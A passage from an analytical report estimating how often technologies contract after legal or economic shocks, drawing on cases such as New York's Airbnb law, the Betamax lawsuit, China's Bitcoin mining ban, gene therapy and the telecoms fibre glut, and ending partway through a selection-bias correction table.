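| Short-term Airbnb listings | over 12,000 | under 2,000 | 85% | WNYC |
| Listings, then registered hosts | about 23,000 | 3,500 (June 2026) | 85% | CRE Daily |
| Airbnb guest-nights in a year | 6.56 million | 2.88 million | 56% | Salinger and colleagues |

The counts start from different levels because they define an active listing differently, but they show a similar fall. Guest-nights probably fell less because Airbnb still offers legal stays of 30 days or more and some hotel rooms. Short-term renting in New York shrank within a year by all these measures, and it has barely recovered. The city approved about 38 percent of the 6,672 applications it received in the first year, and added only about 460 hosts in the year to June 2026. In March 2026 Airbnb asked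 for a two-month pause to cover that summer's World Cup, and the city council refused.

Other cities' rules had smaller effects than New York's. *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation* (Jin, Wagman and Zhong, 2024) found that Chicago's registration rule cut active listings by 16.4 percent over two years, compared with three other cities. Irvine, California, banned short-term rentals outright in 2018, but listings fell by only about 23 percent. New York's rule was probably more effective because the booking companies had to enforce it.

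Salinger and colleagues estimated the effect in other cities by comparing each with a weighted mix of less regulated cities that had followed the same path before the rules changed. They estimated that guest-nights in the year to August 2024 were 57 to 72 percent lower in Boston, and 23 to 29 percent lower in Philadelphia, than they would have been under looser rules. The same test on lightly regulated cities, where little effect was expected, produced an average effect of only about 5 percent. Airbnb still had an interest in a large estimate, and Boston's long slump after the pandemic may have had other causes.

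### Where New York's guests and homes went

*What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?*, from the newsletter datastream, tracked the listings that the law affected. By January 2024, 44 percent had left Airbnb, 42 percent had switched to stays of at least 30 nights, 7 percent had become private rooms, and 7 percent were still taking short stays. Some hosts may have set a 30-night minimum only while they waited for a licence.

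Demand for short-term rentals spread to New Jersey after New York City's crackdown on Airbnb. By the first December, it had risen 54 percent in Jersey City and Newark, according to Travel Weekly's *Airbnb crackdown is a windfall for New York City hotels*. Supply responded more slowly, and The Bergen Record (2024) found no increase in New Jersey listings by March 2024. Datastream estimates that Airbnb activity in the two cities was up 241 percent by 2026, which brought hosts there about $45 million a year, compared with the $290 million that New York's short-term rentals had grossed.

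Hotels gained too, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Boing Boing's *NYC hotels pocket billions after helping push through Airbnb ban* (2025) summarises a study that found increases of up to $19 a night and $2.9 billion in extra income over 18 months. Those two numbers don't fit together, because an extra $19 a night on all of New York's roughly 130,000 hotel rooms would come to about $1.4 billion over that period. To Vima's *New York’s Airbnb crackdown, in force for two years, hasn’t improved housing* gives an average rate of $283 in July 2025, up 7 percent in two years, which is little more than inflation. The city was also paying for tens of thousands of migrants to stay in hotels, which kept them fuller.

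Salinger and colleagues estimated that about 1.1 million of the 3.7 million lost guest-nights moved to other lodging in the city. The other 2.6 million include nights that guests spent in New Jersey instead and nights from trips people didn't take.

The law's supporters had promised more homes for residents, but datastream found little sign of lower rents. It compared areas with many Airbnbs to areas with few in the same borough, adjusting for new construction. It estimated that the law saved a typical renter $52 a year, but the uncertainty ranged from a $71 cost to a $175 saving. Short-term rentals had been only 0.59 percent of the city's rental homes. If all of them had returned to the long-term market, they would have added about as many homes as five months of ordinary construction.

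The effect could be larger elsewhere. To Vima cites a study of Irvine that found rents about 3 percent lower over nearly two years. That study used the rents tenants agreed to pay, while datastream used the rents landlords advertised, which could hide a small effect. In *Homes, Not Hotels*, Stein, Mironova and colleagues (2025) make a different case for the New York law, arguing that allowing rentals without a host present would raise the price of one- and two-family homes because buyers would pay more for homes that could earn rental income.

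### What an order can reach

Courts and regulators had the most effect where one company took part in every transaction. Every Napster search went through Napster's servers, and Airbnb handles every payment on its site, so the authorities could act on one company instead of thousands of users. No company had that role on Gnutella. Courts closed Grokster and disabled LimeWire, but anyone with another program could still use the network. This difference also matters for copyright claims against AI companies, because some of them publish models that anyone can download and run.

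A service can keep growing worldwide after one city restricts it. In court filings, Airbnb put its 2022 net revenue from New York City at $85 million, about 1 percent of its worldwide total. Guests booked about 394 million nights and experiences through Airbnb worldwide in 2022 and about 492 million in 2024, the first full year after the city began enforcing its short-term rental law.

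## Which technologies kept growing after comparable shocks?

Supersonic airliners, American reactor construction and Napster are famous partly because they shrank. A list of such cases can't show how often technologies shrink after shocks, because it leaves out those that kept growing after equally severe shocks. If ten of 50 technologies shrink after a severe shock, the rate is 20 percent, but a historian who studies only those ten would calculate 100 percent.

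Studying only failures also distorts conclusions about causes. If nine of the ten technologies that shrank had faced lawsuits, lawsuits would look fatal. But if 36 of the 40 survivors had faced them too, only nine of the 45 sued technologies would have shrunk. That is 20 percent, the same rate as among all 50, so lawsuits would have made no difference. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) re-examined three well-regarded studies that had selected cases by outcome. Including cases regardless of outcome changed the conclusions of all three. *Insights and Pitfalls* extends the warning to researchers who want to explain only the cases in front of them.

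Looking only at survivors misleads in the other direction. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* describes how business books concentrate on companies that still exist, which makes risky practices look better than they are because the companies those practices ruined are missing.

The four cases here qualified because a court, a government, a safety failure or a loss of funding threatened the technology in one of its largest markets, regardless of what happened afterwards. This rule reduces selection bias but doesn't remove it, since people remember dramatic recoveries more easily than obscure technologies that disappeared.

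### The video recorder

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in November 1975. The next year two film studios, Universal and Disney, sued, arguing that people who taped television programmes at home were infringing copyright and that Sony was liable. The studios wanted damages, a share of Sony's profits, and an order that Sony either stop selling the machine or make it unable to record copyrighted broadcasts (U.S. Supreme Court, *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*, 1984).

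Sony won at trial in October 1979. On 19 October 1981 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that later ruled on Napster, reversed most of that decision and told the trial court to choose a remedy. The table shows American sales alongside the progress of the suit. The sales up to 1983 come from Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films*, and the 1984 figure comes from the Los Angeles Times (1985).

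| Year | Recorders sold | Stage of the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 0.5 million | Trial court rules for Sony |
| 1980 | 0.8 million | Studios' appeal pending |
| 1981 | 1.4 million | Ninth Circuit rules against Sony in October |
| 1982 | 2.0 million | Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
| 1983 | 4.1 million | Supreme Court hears arguments twice |
| 1984 | 7.6 million | Supreme Court rules for Sony in January |

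VCR sales never fell. Growth slowed from 75 percent in 1981 to about 45 percent in 1982, though the recession that year may have contributed. Sales then doubled in 1983, while the ruling against Sony still stood.

The ruling had so little effect partly because no court ever ordered Sony to stop. A week after the decision, American stores were still selling recorders and nearly three million owners were still taping, according to *Prosecution may follow sales of home TV cassettes* (The Press, 1981). Members of Congress also introduced bills to exempt home taping two days after the ruling, according to *Copyright Law* (Wallace, 1982), a congressional briefing. A rival proposal, backed by the studios, would have allowed taping but charged manufacturers a royalty on every machine and blank tape. Congress had passed neither by the time the Supreme Court ruled.

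A royalty would probably not have stopped sales, because recorders were quickly getting cheaper. Dividing Waterman's sales revenue by units gives an average wholesale price of about $930 in 1981, $775 in 1982 and $525 in 1983. A hypothetical royalty of $50 a machine would have offset only a fifth of the 1983 price drop.

On 17 January 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It protected the Betamax video recorder because people could lawfully use it to record a programme and watch it once at a more convenient time. Most owners did this, and the studios couldn't show that it had cost them anything. *Betamax Legacy Plays On* (Los Angeles Times, 2004) reports that a majority of the justices had first wanted to uphold the ruling against Sony, until Sandra Day O'Connor changed sides.

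People in the trade did not think sales depended on that vote. Two weeks before the decision, the newsletter TV Digest (1984) predicted that the Court would largely uphold the ruling against Sony and leave Congress to settle the matter. The same issue forecast record sales of six million recorders that year, and actual sales were higher.

By 1988, 65 percent of American households owned a video recorder, according to a survey reported in the Los Angeles Times (1988). The studios gained too, and by 1986 annual videocassette sales exceeded box-office revenue (Museum of Broadcast Communications, *Betamax Case*).

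The Sony case is evidence about how buyers and shops respond to legal uncertainty, but much weaker evidence about bans. The court order that disabled LimeWire reduced file sharing within the same quarter. If the Ninth Circuit's ruling had led to a similar order against Sony, the studios would still have had to sue the other manufacturers, since at least six Japanese companies were making recorders by 1981.

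### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no company or central bank runs. Computers called miners keep its ledger by racing to guess a number that passes a mathematical test. The winner adds the next batch of transactions and receives new coins. The network's total computing power is measured in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second, or EH/s.

China was the largest centre of Bitcoin mining. Its share had already fallen from 75 percent in 2019 to 44 percent in May 2021, when Chinese miners supplied 70.9 EH/s, according to *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021). The government then ordered miners to shut down, and in July the country's reported computing power was zero.

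The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives the total for the whole network on three dates.

| Date | Network computing power |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2021 | 57 EH/s |
| 21 December 2021 | 194 EH/s |
| February 2022 | 248 EH/s |

The May figures imply that the Bitcoin network's computing power was about 161 EH/s before China's ban, so it had fallen by about 64 percent at the June low. A one-day estimate is noisy because researchers infer computing power from how quickly miners add batches of transactions, which depends partly on luck. DSHR's Blog reports a fall of more than half. The network had nearly recovered in six months and set a record in eight, although China did not lift the ban.

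Bitcoin's rules helped mining recover by raising the income of the miners who remained. In 2021 the network paid out about 900 new coins a day, regardless of the number of miners, and shared them roughly in proportion to computing power. A miner with 1 percent of the total computing power earned about nine coins a day. If half of the total disappeared and that miner stayed, the miner's share would rise to 2 percent and the income to about 18 coins a day. The network takes up to a few weeks to adjust, because it resets the difficulty of mining only after every 2,016 batches of transactions. On 3 July it cut the difficulty by about 28 percent, the largest cut in its history. The price of a coin also roughly doubled between late June and November, so anyone who could plug in a machine had a strong reason to do so.

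Mining machines cost little to ship compared with their value, since a typical one weighed about 15 kilograms and sold for thousands of dollars. Finding buildings with cheap electricity took longer than moving the machines. American mining power rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 EH/s in August and 71 EH/s the following January. Kazakhstan also took in many machines, until power cuts and an internet shutdown interrupted mining there.

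Relocation was only part of the recovery. In the Cambridge centre's data for January 2022, China was back at 21 percent of the world total, about 40 EH/s, or more than half of its level before the ban. The return appeared in the data in a single month, September 2021, too fast for miners to have built hidden sites. The centre thinks many had never stopped, and had disguised their location through foreign servers until they felt safe. The country figures are therefore less reliable than the network total, which doesn't depend on where miners appear to be.

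Bitcoin mining did not contract by the definition used for the other cases, because its yearly computing power did not fall by half. Mining in China may have fallen that much, but some of it was hidden, so this is uncertain. Computing power was about 868 EH/s in late July 2026, some 15 times its 2021 low, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). That was roughly 12 percent below its late-2025 peak, because mining had become less profitable and operators were switching their power supplies to AI data centres, not because of a ban.

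### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, usually inside a modified virus (a vector). Trials in patients began around 1990, and by 1999 researchers were starting more than 100 a year. That September, an 18-year-old American, Jesse Gelsinger, joined a University of Pennsylvania trial for a mild form of an inherited liver disorder. He died four days after doctors infused the vector. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* explains that the virus set off a much stronger immune reaction than it had in other patients, and his organs failed one after another. Two monkeys had suffered similar liver damage in earlier tests.

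The FDA suspended the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000. A second setback came from a French trial for children born without a working immune system. The treatment worked, but two of the children developed a disease like leukaemia. In January 2003 the FDA halted all American trials that used the same type of virus in blood stem cells, then eased the halt in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. Five of 20 children treated this way for the condition eventually developed leukaemia, *Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases* reports.

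Accounts differ on how far gene therapy research fell. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*, a 2024 review, says development basically came to a halt, but trial counts show a milder drop. New trials in the most widely used international register fell by about a quarter, from roughly 115 in 1999 to about 85 in 2003, and returned to about 115 in 2006. Growth beyond that level took longer. *Gene therapies development* found a prominent increase only between 2012 and 2015.

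The effect on funding is harder to trace because biotechnology shares in general collapsed from March 2000, six months after Gelsinger's death, which would have left investors with less money for gene therapy anyway. *Gene therapies development* suggests that investors returned after 2012, when the European Union approved Glybera, a treatment for a rare inability to break down fats. That was 13 years after Gelsinger's death, and the United States approved its first gene therapies five years later, in 2017. Hardly anyone bought Glybera, and its maker gave it up that same year.

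The case therefore counts as a long delay, with about 13 years until the first Western approval. It also roughly fits the definition of a stall, because the number of trials per year had no lasting growth over about the same period. But the shock did not cause the whole delay. Gene therapy had no approved product in 1999, and new drugs commonly take a decade or more to get from a first trial to the market. The seven years in which yearly trials were below their old level are a better estimate of the delay the shock caused, though the biotechnology slump also contributed to them.

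China offers a partial comparison, since regulators there approved Gendicine, a gene therapy for cancer, in 2003. In 2008 the FDA refused to review an American company's application to sell a similar product. Looser rules thus allowed faster approval. But the evidence that Gendicine helped patients was thin, so Western patients may not have lost much by waiting for that drug.

Gene therapy eventually recovered more because of better vectors than because of lighter regulation. Researchers found that the virus had caused the leukaemia by inserting its gene next to another gene that can cause cancer when switched on. They redesigned that type of virus to make it less likely to activate neighbouring genes, and made more use of a different virus that seldom inserts itself into the patient's DNA. The first gene therapy approved in the United States for an inherited disease, in December 2017, used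 this second virus to treat a form of blindness.

### Optical fibre after the telecoms crash

Telephone and internet companies spent heavily in the late 1990s on optical fibre, thin glass strands that carry data as light. Many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every three months, but the AT&T researchers Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) showed in *Growth of the Internet* that it was doubling roughly every year. They date the industry's crash to when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic.

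*Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) estimates that American companies increased their long-distance capacity about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Their miles of fibre grew fivefold, and new equipment that sent many colours of light through one strand raised each strand's capacity about a hundredfold. The gap between the growth in capacity and the growth in traffic follows from the doubling times.

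| Over the four years | Growth |
|---|---|
| Traffic, if it had doubled every three months | 2^16, or about 65,500 times |
| Potential fibre capacity | about 500 times |
| Traffic, doubling every year | 2^4, or 16 times |

Capacity had thus grown about 31 times as much as traffic. If companies had added no more capacity, traffic that doubled every year would have taken five years to catch up. Traffic growth later slowed to roughly 50 percent a year, and at that rate catching up takes more than eight years. The figure of 500 is an upper limit, because companies had installed the new equipment on only a small part of the fibre.

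Spending on building networks fell sharply after 2000. Telecommunications revenue at Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from about $5.1 billion in 2000 to about $1.6 billion in 2002. American network companies' total capital spending roughly halved between 2000 and 2003, and two decades later it was still below its 2000 level, even before adjusting for inflation.

Internet use kept growing after the telecom crash. American traffic roughly quadrupled between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002, as it would have without the crash, because the cables were already in the ground. The network owners' bankruptcies also made capacity cheaper, because buyers who had paid little for the networks could make money at prices that would have ruined the builders. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables around the world, failed in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. An investor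 from Singapore then bought 61.5 percent of the company for $250 million, which valued the whole business at about 3 percent of those debts.

Odlyzko wrote on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers, that Global Crossing's business plan had assumed traffic would double each year, which was about right. But the company wrongly expected rivals to struggle to get the special cable, ships and permits. Competitors who believed the myth that traffic was growing much faster built so much that prices collapsed for everyone. Unlike a ban or a lawsuit, the overbuilding that caused this shock also protected users from it by lowering prices.

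The protection was limited to long-distance lines. In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko expected other bottlenecks to limit growth despite the glut, above all the "last mile", the connection from the network to each home. Companies still had to pay for those connections after the crash, and unused cables under the Atlantic did not reduce their cost.

### Why some recovered faster

| | Deepest fall | Time to recover | Where people could carry on | Already in place |
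|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video recorder | None | None needed | Everywhere, since no court stopped sales | Nearly 3 million American recorders in 1981 |
| Bitcoin mining | More than half of computing power | About eight months | Any country with cheap electricity | Working machines that owners could ship |
| Gene therapy | About a quarter of new trials | About 7 years for trials, 13 for a Western approval | Several countries, with the same safety problem | No approved product |
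| Optical fibre | About half of US network investment, none of traffic | Traffic needed none, investment more than 20 years | Wherever cables already ran | Far more cable than traffic required |

Bitcoin mining recovered by moving abroad because the obstacle was one country's law. Moving could do little for gene therapy, although researchers worked in many countries, because the vectors were equally dangerous everywhere. Fibre couldn't move, but the crash hardly affected its users. Mobility therefore matters mainly when one government causes the shock and other governments disagree with it. New York's Airbnb hosts couldn't respond this way because they couldn't move their rooms elsewhere.

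Demand was strong in all four cases, so it does not explain the differences well. Patients with fatal inherited diseases wanted gene therapy at least as badly as television viewers wanted a recorder. But Sony could supply a working machine at a falling price, while doctors had no reliable treatment to offer until the vectors improved.

Equipment that people had already bought or built helped technologies survive shocks in two ways. First, it stayed useful. Fibre and mining machines could still be used after the original investors lost money or permission, as American reactors could after utilities stopped ordering new ones. Second, its owners could vote. Nearly three million homes had recorders, and members of Congress acted within two days of the ruling. Concorde had only two airlines to defend it, and few people who lived under its route had ever flown in it.

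The potential reach of a legal threat was a poor predictor of the damage it did. The studios' suit put the whole American market for video recorders at risk but did not visibly reduce sales, while China's order removed more than half of the world's Bitcoin mining power within weeks. Recorder makers also had far more time to adapt than miners did. More than two years passed between the Ninth Circuit's ruling and the Supreme Court's reversal, and annual sales roughly tripled in that time. After Fukushima, government ownership of the builders protected China's nuclear programme.

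## How often do technologies contract after such shocks?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often technologies contract after a legal or economic shock. *Decline processes in technological innovation systems*, a paper on energy technologies, reports that as late as 2025 researchers had not systematically analysed what drives established technologies into decline. Several collections come close to answering the question, but each lacks at least one of the things needed to calculate a base rate, which are the technologies that survived, the shocks, and a measure of use.

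### What the existing collections count

Maas, who studies AI governance, compiled the longest list of technologies that people held back. By 2022 it had about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though Maas cautioned that many needed much more research. Some of the candidates, such as nuclear-powered aircraft and enormous bombs that nobody built, never had users and so could not contract.

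Other candidates had users but may have lost them for ordinary reasons. Electric cars had a large share of the small American car market around 1900 and then almost disappeared. One explanation is that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. A simpler one is that batteries stored too little energy for long journeys, in which case petrol cars replaced electric ones because they were more practical. Even without the doubtful cases, we couldn't use the list to calculate how often attempts to restrain a technology succeed, because it omits the attempts that failed.

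AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has the same gap. It covers three cases in depth: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate), and trials that infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. It also lists eleven unexamined suggestions, from airships to fracking. According to the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature for technologies that somebody had resisted. Of the three cases covered in depth, only nuclear power was ever used on a large scale. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the group also doubts how much resistance the cases demonstrate, mainly because it is unclear who could have captured the value. Some of these technologies may have lacked anyone who would profit from them.

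A list of bans is a better starting point, since a ban is a shock and not an outcome. Kevin Kelly's essay *The Futility of Prohibition*, published on The Technium, counts about 40 cases in the last 1,000 years in which a nation, culture or religious group prohibited a technology. Kelly concludes that such bans are rare and mostly short, and that a technology banned in one place thrives in another. However, his chart of how long bans lasted includes only bans that had ended, which makes recent bans look shorter than they are. For example, it would omit a 1990 ban that was still in force but include one from the same year that collapsed after five years. The essay also gives no figures for how far use fell during a ban.

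The largest dataset on the use of technologies is HATCH, short for Historical Adoption of Technologies. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, used a version with 5,990 national series on 130 technologies in 228 countries. They fitted a logistic curve to each series, the S-shape of a technology that spreads slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

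use in year t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the year when use reaches half the ceiling, and k is the speed of growth. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes ln(81)/k years, or about 4.4/k. The median k was 0.16, which gives 27.5 years.

This method can't find contractions, because a logistic curve with a positive growth rate (k) only rises. Greene and colleagues dropped every series that had a negative k or whose curve explained less than 95 percent of the variation. A technology that grew for 20 years and then lost half its users would usually fail the second test. They kept 1,750 series, or 29 percent. Most of the dropped series probably failed for other reasons, such as noisy data, but any contractions are likely to be among them. Greene and colleagues wanted to measure growth, and they acknowledge that the data favour technologies that succeeded in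 the market.

HATCH also has no record of laws or lawsuits. The features the team recorded, such as a technology's size and complexity and a country's wealth, explained at most 32 percent of the differences in speed. Shocks could explain part of the rest, but testing that would require matching thousands of series to each country's legal history.

Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, searched the electricity statistics of 105 countries and of larger regions for ten-year periods between 1960 and 2018 in which coal, oil or gas declined. They found 245. In 147 cases the fall was more than 5 percent of total electricity supply, but those 147 include some governments' pledges to phase out coal, which had not yet been carried out.

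We can't tell from the 147 declines how much each fuel's own output shrank, because the team measured each fall against a country's whole electricity supply. If coal drops from 60 to 50 percent of a constant supply, its output falls by a sixth, but this counts as a 10-point decline. If oil drops from 4 percent to nothing, it loses all its output, but the fall is too small to be among the 147. In most of the larger episodes, another fuel, nuclear power or renewables took over. An oil shock made some of these switches urgent, while others happened because the replacement was cheaper, so shocks don't explain all the episodes.

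Data on the decline of technologies are scarce. MacRae's thesis *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (2018) found that data series on decline were rarer than series on growth, and used only 25. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) lists 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years, in 11 series. But these series are mostly records of performance, such as the longest bridge span, and the possible causes of the plateaus include physical limits and the Second World War. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* addresses the question most directly. It argues that regulation has sometimes stopped progress in one industry while leaving most technologies alone, but does not estimate how often this happens.

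### Sixteen cases

Without a published figure, the best substitute is a count of well-documented cases. The table includes a technology if it already had users when a legal or economic shock, or a safety failure that led to one, threatened it in the place named. The fall shown is the deepest, in yearly terms, within about the next ten years.

| Technology and place | Shock | Yearly measure | Fall | Recovery | Main cause disputed? |
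|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners, worldwide | Grounding in 2000, then a slump in air travel | Passenger flights | 100% | None by 2026 | Yes |
| Bendectin, US | Lawsuits up to 1983 | Use of the drug | 100% | Back on sale after 30 years | No |
| Contraceptive coils, US | Lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s | Share of women using contraception | About 70% | About 30 years | Yes |
| Music file sharing, US | Court rulings in 2005 and 2010 | Tracks downloaded | About 70% | None | Yes |
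| Peer-to-peer lending, China | Rules from 2016, then closures | Lending | 100% | None | Yes |
| Short-term rentals, New York City | Registration law, 2023 | Airbnb guest-nights | 56% | Very little by 2026 | No |
| Nuclear reactors, US | Licensing changes from 1971, weaker demand from 1974 | Orders | 100% | Two projects after about 30 years | Yes |
| Small aircraft, US | Recession from 1980, rising liability costs | Aircraft shipped | 92% by 1986 | None | Yes |
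| Optical fibre, US | Telecoms crash, 2000–02 | Network investment | About 50% | More than 20 years | No |
| Whooping-cough vaccine, US | Lawsuits from 1982 | Children vaccinated | Almost none | Not needed | – |
| Medical implants, US | Suppliers' withdrawal from 1990 | Operations | None | Not needed | – |
| Prescription drugs, US | Approval law, 1962 | Prescriptions | None | Not needed | – |
| Peer-to-peer lending, US | Securities order, 2008 | Lending | None lasting a year | About nine months | – |
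| Video recorders, US | Appeal ruling, 1981 | Sales | None | Not needed | – |
| Bitcoin mining, worldwide | Chinese ban, 2021 | Computing power | Under half over the year | About eight months | No |
| Gene therapy, worldwide | Patient's death in 1999, trial halts | New trials | About 25% | About seven years | Yes |

The first six technologies lost at least half of their use. Reactors, small aircraft and optical fibre lost at least half of their new production or investment, but people kept using the existing equipment. The last seven did neither. Six technologies therefore contracted if we count only falls in use, and nine if we also count falls in new production or investment.

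Several choices affect these totals. Nuclear power is counted once, despite the later accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, because further shocks to an already weakened industry are not independent cases. Napster is not counted separately because it was one company's service and its users moved to other file-sharing networks. Uptake of the British whooping-cough vaccine fell by more than half after a health scare, but the vaccine is excluded because treating the fall in demand as both the shock and the result would be circular. Two of Koretsky and Stegmaier's examples are also excluded: cloud seeding, because there is no clear yearly count after its funding dried up, and the incandescent bulb, because LED lamps were replacing it while the European ban took effect.

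For medicines and implants, the count is based on patients' use. If it were based on new products instead, both would qualify as contractions, because the number of new drugs per year fell by more than half after 1962 and applications to sell new high-risk implants fell by about half after 1990. The total would then be 11 of 16.

### From a count to a probability

Nine of 16 is 56 percent, but luck has a large effect on a sample this small. A standard remedy is to treat the true rate as unknown and start from a weak assumption about it. One such assumption, which statisticians call the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, has the same effect as adding half a contraction and half a survival to the record:

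estimated rate = (contractions + 0.5) / (cases + 1)

For the table, the formula gives 9.5 / 17, which is again 56 percent. The adjustment matters more when the sample is smaller or the count is near zero. If three technologies met a shock and none contracted, the raw rate would be zero, which is far too few cases to justify, while the formula gives 12.5 percent. The same method gives a range that contains the true rate with 95 percent probability, provided the cases are a fair sample.

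| What counts as a contraction | Count | Estimated rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, new production or the arrival of new products halved | 11 of 16 | 68% | 44–87% |
| Use or new production halved | 9 of 16 | 56% | 33–78% |
| Use halved | 6 of 16 | 38% | 17–62% |
| Use or new production halved worldwide | 5 of 16 | 32% | 13–56% |
| Use or new production fell by 90% | 5 of 16 | 32% | 13–56% |
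| Use or new production halved, and the main cause is undisputed | 3 of 16 | 21% | 6–42% |

The ranges are wide, but they should be wider, because the cases are not independent. Twelve of the 16 are American, and five of those (Bendectin, coils, small aircraft, the whooping-cough vaccine and implants) come from the same expansion of product liability in American courts. If those courts were unusually harsh, all five cases would reflect it, and the table would overstate the danger that lawsuits pose elsewhere.

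The table shows no sign that one type of legal shock does more damage than another. Authorities ordered a halt in seven cases, counting the temporary grounding of Concorde, and four of those technologies contracted. In eight others the shock was a lawsuit, a stricter approval rule or a rise in legal costs, and four of those technologies also contracted. Optical fibre is the only case of a purely economic shock, so the table provides almost no evidence about such shocks.

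### Disputed causes

Three of the nine contractions, those of fibre investment, Bendectin and New York's rentals, have an undisputed main cause. The other six have at least two plausible causes. For small aircraft, these include rising legal costs and a recession.

Counting those six as if the shock had no effect gives the 21 percent in the last row, but that goes too far, because a shock contributed to all of them. Leaving them out is fairer. Three of the ten remaining cases contracted, for an estimate of 32 percent. This still biases the estimate downward, because slow collapses tend to have several explanations and so are more likely to be left out, while survivors always stay in the count.

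Coal power shows how easily a law can get the credit for a decline that was already under way. *Coal phase-out pledges follow peak coal* (Lægreid, Cherp and Jewell, 2023) compares, across 56 countries, the year coal capacity peaked with the year the country joined an international alliance to phase out coal. Of the countries that had done both, more than 90 percent peaked at least five years before joining, and half peaked at least 20 years before. Something similar may have happened with nuclear reactors, which utilities had begun to defer before the Three Mile Island accident.

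### One country or the whole world

Legal shocks are usually national, and many of the contractions are too. Five of the nine probably count worldwide as well:

- Concorde's two airlines were the entire market for supersonic travel.
- American companies built most of the world's small aircraft.
- Chinese platforms lent more than all others combined, so closing them probably halved the world total.
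- Reactor construction starts worldwide peaked in the mid-1970s and were less than half as high ten years later.
- Corning sold optical fibre around the world, and its telecoms revenue fell by 69 percent in two years.

Coils stayed common outside the United States, and Airbnb kept growing outside New York. It is unclear whether Bendectin use and file sharing contracted worldwide, because comparable figures for the rest of the world are hard to find. If both did, the count would be seven and the estimate would be 44 percent.

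The electricity data show the same contrast on a larger scale. Of the 43 declines of at least 5 percent of supply that Vinichenko and colleagues examined in the larger electricity systems, 37 were in single countries, five were in world regions, and one was global, when oil lost 5 percent of world supply between 1977 and 1987. Of the 11 falls greater than 30 percent of supply, ten happened in countries that generated less than 50 terawatt-hours a year, about a hundredth of what the United States generates. In systems above 1,000 terawatt-hours, falls greater than 10 percent were rare. The main exception was American coal, which lost 19 percent of supply between 2008 and 2018.

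They explain this by the variety within a large system, which has more kinds of power station, more regions and more political interests, so one cause seldom affects all of it at once. The argument should also hold for other technologies. When a market is spread over many jurisdictions, a court or regulator can usually reach only part of it. Bitcoin miners, for example, could ship their machines out of China. The argument holds less well when production is concentrated in one country, as it was for small aircraft, or when the whole fleet depends on one company's support, as with Concorde.

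### How far the threshold matters

Changing the threshold affects the count less than changing the measure does. A threshold of 25 percent would add gene therapy, raising the count to ten of 16 and the estimate to 62 percent. A threshold of 60 percent would remove New York's rentals and optical fibre, lowering the count to seven and the estimate to 44 percent. Concorde, Bendectin, Chinese lending, reactor orders and small aircraft would still count at 90 percent. These nearly total contractions are more than half of those in the table, so the result does not depend much on a few borderline cases.

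A low threshold has a different problem because sales of successful products often slump without any legal shock. In *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis looked for such slumps in the sales of ten household products, such as dishwashers, in 19 countries. They counted a slump when sales had taken off and then fell for at least two years in a row, to at least 10 percent below their peak. They found slumps in 148 of at most 190 combinations of product and country. On average, sales fell by 29 percent and took eight years to regain the old peak.

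Recessions started some of these slumps. Others began when buyers were waiting for a better version, or when enthusiasts had already bought the product and ordinary buyers were not yet interested. *Blazing saddles* gives that last explanation for a fall in video recorder sales. That slump came in the late 1980s, after Sony had won in court, so a historian who set the threshold for a contraction at 10 percent could easily have blamed the lawsuit.

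The frequency of slumps also depends heavily on how they are defined. Chandrasekaran and Tellis cite one earlier study that found slumps in up to half of 32 consumer electronics products in the United States, and another that found them in 96 percent of 23 products. The second counted any two consecutive years below the previous peak as a slump. The table's threshold for a contraction, a fall of half, is much deeper than the average slump, so ordinary sales cycles are unlikely to explain many of the contractions. The definition of a stall, ten years without growth, is less reliable at excluding ordinary slumps. The average slump lasts eight years, so some stalls would occur without any shock, and gene therapy's stall could be partly an ordinary slump.

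The ten-year window hardly affects the count, because eight of the nine technologies that contracted had fallen by half within about four years of the shock or peak. Surveys of the ninth, coils, are too far apart to tell. A shorter window may suit newer technologies better. In Greene and colleagues' data, the oldest technology, from 1743, took 44 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, while the newest, from 2011, took about seven. Ten years covers less than a quarter of the first period and all of the second.

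### Selection by fame

A more serious weakness of all these estimates is that fame still affects which cases get into the table, even though it includes survivors. Historians have written far more about Concorde than about the many products whose makers were sued, settled and kept selling them. Half the survivors in the table are there only because somebody studied the shock for another reason or because the escape was dramatic.

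A simple correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose a technology that contracted was r times as likely to enter the table as one that survived an equally severe shock. Each survivor in the table then stands for r survivors in the world, and

true rate = contractions / (contractions + r × survivors)

| If contractions were this many times as likely to be in the table | Use or new production halved | Use halved |
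|---|---|---|
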